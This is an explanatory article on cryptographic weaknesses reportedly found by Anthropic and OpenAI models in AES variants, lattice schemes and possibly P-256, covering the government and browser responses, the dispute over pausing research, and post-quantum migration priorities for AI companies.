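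The new attack on AES works only on a version cut down to seven rounds. Full AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key, and AES-256, the usual choice for weight files, uses 14. Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that cryptographers had attacked seven-round AES several times before. The new attack is faster by a factor of 200 to 800, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

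The low cost is more worrying than either result. *AI model cracks encryption schemes* puts it at about $100,000 per attack, at Anthropic's prices for using the model. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours, and the researcher working with the model had no background in cryptography. Two people needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES method was correct, but a criminal with a practical attack could skip this check and try it on a key.

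Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, pointed to CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of that ability. Its creators thought AI might soon match the best published attacks and in some cases exceed them.

### A quantum attack on module lattices

In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) traces the November results to an internal research version of Claude. Anthropic wrote up the results in four papers and shared them on 16 November with several outside cryptographers, who, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed them.

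The main paper's title leaked after Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of it so that he could later prove he had known it. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. Anyone can test guesses against a hash, so it hides a text only if the text is hard to guess.

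The size of a module lattice depends on two numbers. The degree, *n*, is the number of columns in each of the shifted blocks that make up the equations, and is 256 in both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The rank, *k*, is the number of blocks along a side, and is three in ML-KEM-768.

The best earlier attacks ignore the pattern inside the blocks, and the number of steps they take grows exponentially with *n*, so doubling *n* roughly squares it. Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits the pattern and, at a fixed rank, takes *n*^O(log *n*) steps, which means *n* raised to a power that grows like the logarithm of *n*. This quasi-polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth, but the number of steps can be very large even for small *n*.

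The formulas in this table are invented, but they have the right general form and show how an attack can be better in theory yet useless in practice.

| Degree *n* | Exponential attack, 2^(*n*/2) steps | Quasi-polynomial attack, *n*^(16 log₂ *n*) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,136 |

The second attack becomes faster than the first when *n* reaches about 5,000, but neither is remotely feasible at that size. A smaller constant in the exponent would change this. If it were 1 instead of 16, the figure for *n* = 256 would drop from 2^1,024 to 2^64, and ML-KEM would be in serious trouble. Cryptographers therefore care about the result even though nobody can use it.

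The real attack is also infeasible at today's parameter sizes. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of each standard, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks on ML-KEM-512 need only about as much computing as a search for a 128-bit AES key, and they run on ordinary computers, where each operation takes far fewer resources.

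The attack's running time also depends on rank. CIRG gives the full running time as *n* raised to the power poly(*k*) log *n*, where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in the rank *k*. If that polynomial were *k*², going from rank 2 to rank 4 would quadruple the exponent. ML-KEM-512 has rank 2 and ML-KEM-1024 has rank 4, while *n* stays at 256 in both. ML-KEM's designers therefore happened to add strength in the way that slows this attack most. Aaronson, whom Tsai quotes, thinks the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the running time that higher rank adds.

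FN-DSA seems more exposed. Ryan includes it among the schemes that the results could affect, and it gets its extra strength by doubling *n* from 512 to 1,024. The attack is no more practical against FN-DSA now, but a better version might threaten it sooner.

CIRG found that the other three papers strengthen the theory behind schemes that use lattices without this structure, such as FrodoKEM. Anthropic also told the group that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence of security, though its strength depends on how hard Anthropic looked. CIRG asks AI labs to publish what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent.

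Anthropic proved its results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Afterwards the company said its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA had fallen, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, with a running time that grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially. These attacks build on another AI result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are to solve.

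CIRG advises organisations to continue migrating to the new standards, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography than to run the new attack. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support. It also wants standards bodies to approve more public-key schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

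An AI developer can follow both recommendations with little overhead when wrapping the keys to weight files. A FrodoKEM ciphertext at the highest security level takes about 20 kilobytes, which would be a burden in every TLS connection but is negligible next to a two-terabyte file. The developer could encrypt the data key under secrets from both ML-KEM-1024 and FrodoKEM, so a thief would have to break both structured and unstructured lattices to decrypt the weights.

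### What the government and the companies have stated

On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies did not name any algorithms but, after consulting the companies, judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

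The NSA issued a separate advisory the same day, telling owners of national security systems and their suppliers to speed up the move to post-quantum algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that operators should find and remove methods the government has not approved, including some widely used on websites. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI labs in endorsing faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

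On 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing "the recent research results reported by Anthropic". It also called for a much faster transition and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older standards. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the quoted wording seems to refer to the published lattice papers, which would leave the undisclosed findings unaddressed.

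Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest account on 5 December. They said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so no software patch can remove them, and users have to change algorithms. The labs also said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

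No outsider has publicly confirmed that last point. But the NSA has presumably seen the findings, and it is moving US classified systems to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It would be unlikely to do so if the findings had weakened those algorithms.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, cites unnamed sources who say the government and the labs had been discussing the problem since the summer, with Google involved to a lesser extent. By this account, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

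### Is P-256 broken?

Neither the agencies nor the labs have said which algorithms are affected. Most of the argument is about 256-bit elliptic curves. It began with Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code and concluded on 2 December that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought.

Valsorda's main evidence is a list in the NSA advisory of things to look for in an inventory. The list includes every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, so P-256 is on it. It also includes EdDSA, a signature method whose usual form, Ed25519, uses another 256-bit curve, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly works at about the same size. RSA is not on the list, and the advisory accepts RSA-3072 and P-384 for roots of trust that operators cannot yet move to ML-DSA.

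He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA described the discoveries as a significant threat alongside quantum computing. A better quantum algorithm would hardly be a significant threat without a quantum computer to run it on.

Hurst, who has run certificate authorities, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would probably have written the same list with or without a new attack. This is a good objection, because a list that would be the same either way is almost no evidence of an attack.

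Google supplied better evidence on 3 December, when it announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys but would still accept P-384 and RSA. This makes little sense as a defence against quantum computers, because Shor's algorithm breaks all three, but it does make sense against an attack by ordinary computers that breaks the smaller curves first. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, accepts that the decision "backs Filippo [Valsorda]".

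The timing suggests that Google is not just following the NSA, although its announcement recommends the NSA's older list of approved algorithms. The NSA has preferred P-384 for years, but Chrome did nothing about P-256 until the week of the advisory. The decision also creates a lot of work for Google, whose own certificate authority has more certificates to reissue than any other.

Two other reports are consistent with this evidence. According to Hurst, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, describes a significant advance in "classical" cryptanalysis (attacks using ordinary computers) against at least one widely deployed public-key system. Mozilla did not name the system, but its description supports Valsorda's second inference. According to Soghoian, Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. The source is anonymous, and Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken"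 differently from most people.

Whether AI systems have found a weakness in RSA is a separate dispute. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes on SMBlog that he suspects the AI systems have made no progress on factoring, because the NSA still accepts RSA. Prince's remark is weak evidence of an attack on RSA, since he was advising people on what to replace, and that advice is sound whether or not the briefing covered RSA.

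An attack on 256-bit curves now seems more likely than not. Its practicality is unknown and could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if any attack takes less work than the algorithm was designed to require, even if the attack is impractical. The best published attack using ordinary computers takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, or 2^128 for P-256 and 2^192 for P-384. If the labs had found a method that needed only the cube root, P-256 would take 2^85 steps to break. A million machines, each running a billion steps a second, would need more than 1,200 years for one key. P-384 would take 2^128 steps, the strength intended for P-256.

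That hypothetical attack would fit the public statements well, but so would a much stronger one. An attack on P-256 with 2^70 steps would take the same million machines two weeks. Few organisations could run it, so an official could still truthfully deny an "immediate and widespread" threat. Valsorda reads the phrase roughly this way, as a hint that the attack is expensive and barely practical.

According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were over-reading the advisories and that migration was a strategic priority, not an emergency. Experts who spoke to Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly.

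### Browsers and certificate authorities

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets the deadline at 15 March 2027. From then on, Chrome will show a full-page warning if any certificate authority in a website's chain of trust has a P-256 key. For now, Chrome will not check the website's own key, although Google strongly encourages operators to replace it too.

Starting with the certificate authorities makes sense because their keys last for years and can sign certificates for any website. If breaking a key costs millions of dollars, an attacker will spend the money on an authority's key first.

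Hurst counted 340 affected authority certificates, which belong to eight of the 43 organisations in Chrome's programme. About 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on these 340. Google's authority accounts for 15.2 percentage points, Sectigo for 5.8 and SSL.com for 2.0. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority on the web, already uses P-384.

Most website owners will barely notice, because nearly all the affected certificates expire before the deadline and their replacements can come from a stronger chain. The certificate authorities have to do the work, and the amount depends on their crypto-agility. SSL.com has 52 intermediate certificates with elliptic-curve keys, and 48 of them already use a curve larger than P-256. Google's authority has nine, all on P-256. Hurst, who founded that authority, defends the original choice on the grounds that everyone expected a quantum computer to break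 P-256 and P-384 at about the same time, so P-384 seemed to offer nothing in return for its longer signatures.

Chrome's rule leaves two gaps that matter to AI companies. It exempts private certificate authorities, which companies commonly use for connections between their own servers, and it applies only to Chrome. A program that sends prompts to a model, or an agent that calls a tool, usually relies on a list of trusted roots in its operating system or software library, and will keep accepting P-256 authorities until someone changes that list.

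The two labs have not said whether their own deadline, the first half of 2027, covers hardware they rent from cloud companies, which they could not migrate alone.

### The dispute over pausing research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. According to the second-hand account in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs had complied.

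On 6 December Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA was considering rules for such research (reprinted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the possible rules include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on commercial use of AI models to find weaknesses in cryptography. Soghoian, summarising the Reuters story, writes that the NSA had already shut down the labs' research and wanted a "first look" at future findings. In their own statement a day earlier, the labs did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

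The argument for a pause is that each new finding could be stolen and used before defenders can respond. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. A thief could easily copy a description of an attack and start using it at once, while defenders need years to replace the algorithm.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, replied that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs quote this argument in their statement and have an obvious interest in it, but their own experience supports it. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. If an attack on a new scheme costs about $100,000, as the July results did, the cost will not stop a government that has a capable enough model.

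A pause would also stop the labs from testing ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the best tools available, just as the internet is switching to these algorithms. Anthropic's lattice papers show why that testing is useful. If ML-KEM has a serious flaw, it would be far better to learn of it in 2027 than after everyone has migrated. Limits on commercial users could also hinder testing, because a model that refuses to attack widely used cryptography is less useful to an academic who wants to test a standard.

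Soghoian raises a different worry, about who controls the findings. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so seeing a weakness first would let it exploit the weakness before anyone else learned of it. He would rather have cryptographers briefed and free to speak, with NIST speaking for the government. As he understands it, the outsiders who know the details have had to promise to keep them secret.

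Restricting publication is much easier to defend than restricting research. Publishing a working attack on P-256 this month would expose systems that nobody can fix in time. But operators need to know which algorithms to remove, and naming those algorithms would give attackers little help. Operators currently have to infer them from a browser's deadline and an anonymous source.

### Why signatures became urgent

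Until December, most migration plans put key exchange first and signatures later, because nobody could forge a signature without a working quantum computer. An attack that runs on ordinary computers would undermine that schedule, because anyone who could afford the computing could forge a signature without waiting for new hardware. Hurst gives the examples of impersonating a server and signing a software update. Valsorda writes that post-quantum authentication "went from a later thing to a now thing". There would also be little warning, because outsiders can follow the progress of quantum computers from published experiments but would see no sign of a government secretly running an attack on a few thousand rented processors.

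Operators should still upgrade key exchange first where it is not yet post-quantum, because traffic that has already been recorded can't be protected later and the fix is easy. After that, they should rank keys by how much an attacker would gain from breaking them. An expensive attack is worth running against a company's root key, but probably not against the temporary key of a single chat. The order below combines this principle with Valsorda's and Hurst's advice.

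| Order | Older key | What an attacker could do with it | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X25519 or P-256 key exchange without ML-KEM | Read recorded prompts, training data or weights | Switch both ends to a hybrid |
| 2 | P-256 keys that wrap the keys to weight files | Decrypt a stolen weight file | Re-wrap with ML-KEM-1024 |
| 3 | Private certificate authorities | Impersonate any server on the internal network | Move to ML-DSA, or to RSA-3072 or P-384 as a stopgap |
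| 4 | Keys that sign firmware, software updates and models | Install malicious code or doctored weights | The same, where the devices can accept a new key |
| 5 | Login keys of engineers and machines | Enter training servers | Update the login software and issue new keys |
| 6 | Keys of public websites | Impersonate one service | Replace at the next renewal |

The first row covers the public chat service, programs that call the model, connections behind a company such as Cloudflare, and private links between data centres.

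Even if 256-bit curves are weak, X25519MLKEM768 is still the right choice for most connections because nearly everything supports it. An operator that controls both ends of a link could instead pair ML-KEM-1024 with P-384, which would also follow CIRG's advice to use the highest level available.

For logins, Valsorda recommends version 10.6 of OpenSSH, the standard program for controlling remote servers, with keys that combine ML-DSA and Ed25519. An attacker would have to forge both signatures. Login keys commonly use Ed25519 alone, and at an AI company such a key may give access to a machine with decrypted model weights in its memory.

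Operators cannot replace the P-256 keys behind Intel's attestations. AMD's and Nvidia's P-384 keys should resist this kind of attack for longer. Until Intel changes its signatures, a list of approved machines would help, as it does against stolen attestation keys. A second, post-quantum signature from each machine would also help.

Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will take down important systems. The day before the NSA's advisory, Ryan warned that people who hurry to change keys or settings can make mistakes that expose their data. For signatures, the most likely mistake is to add an ML-DSA root and forget to remove the P-256 one. An operator can test for this by presenting a certificate from the old authority to each program on the network and checking that they all refuse it.
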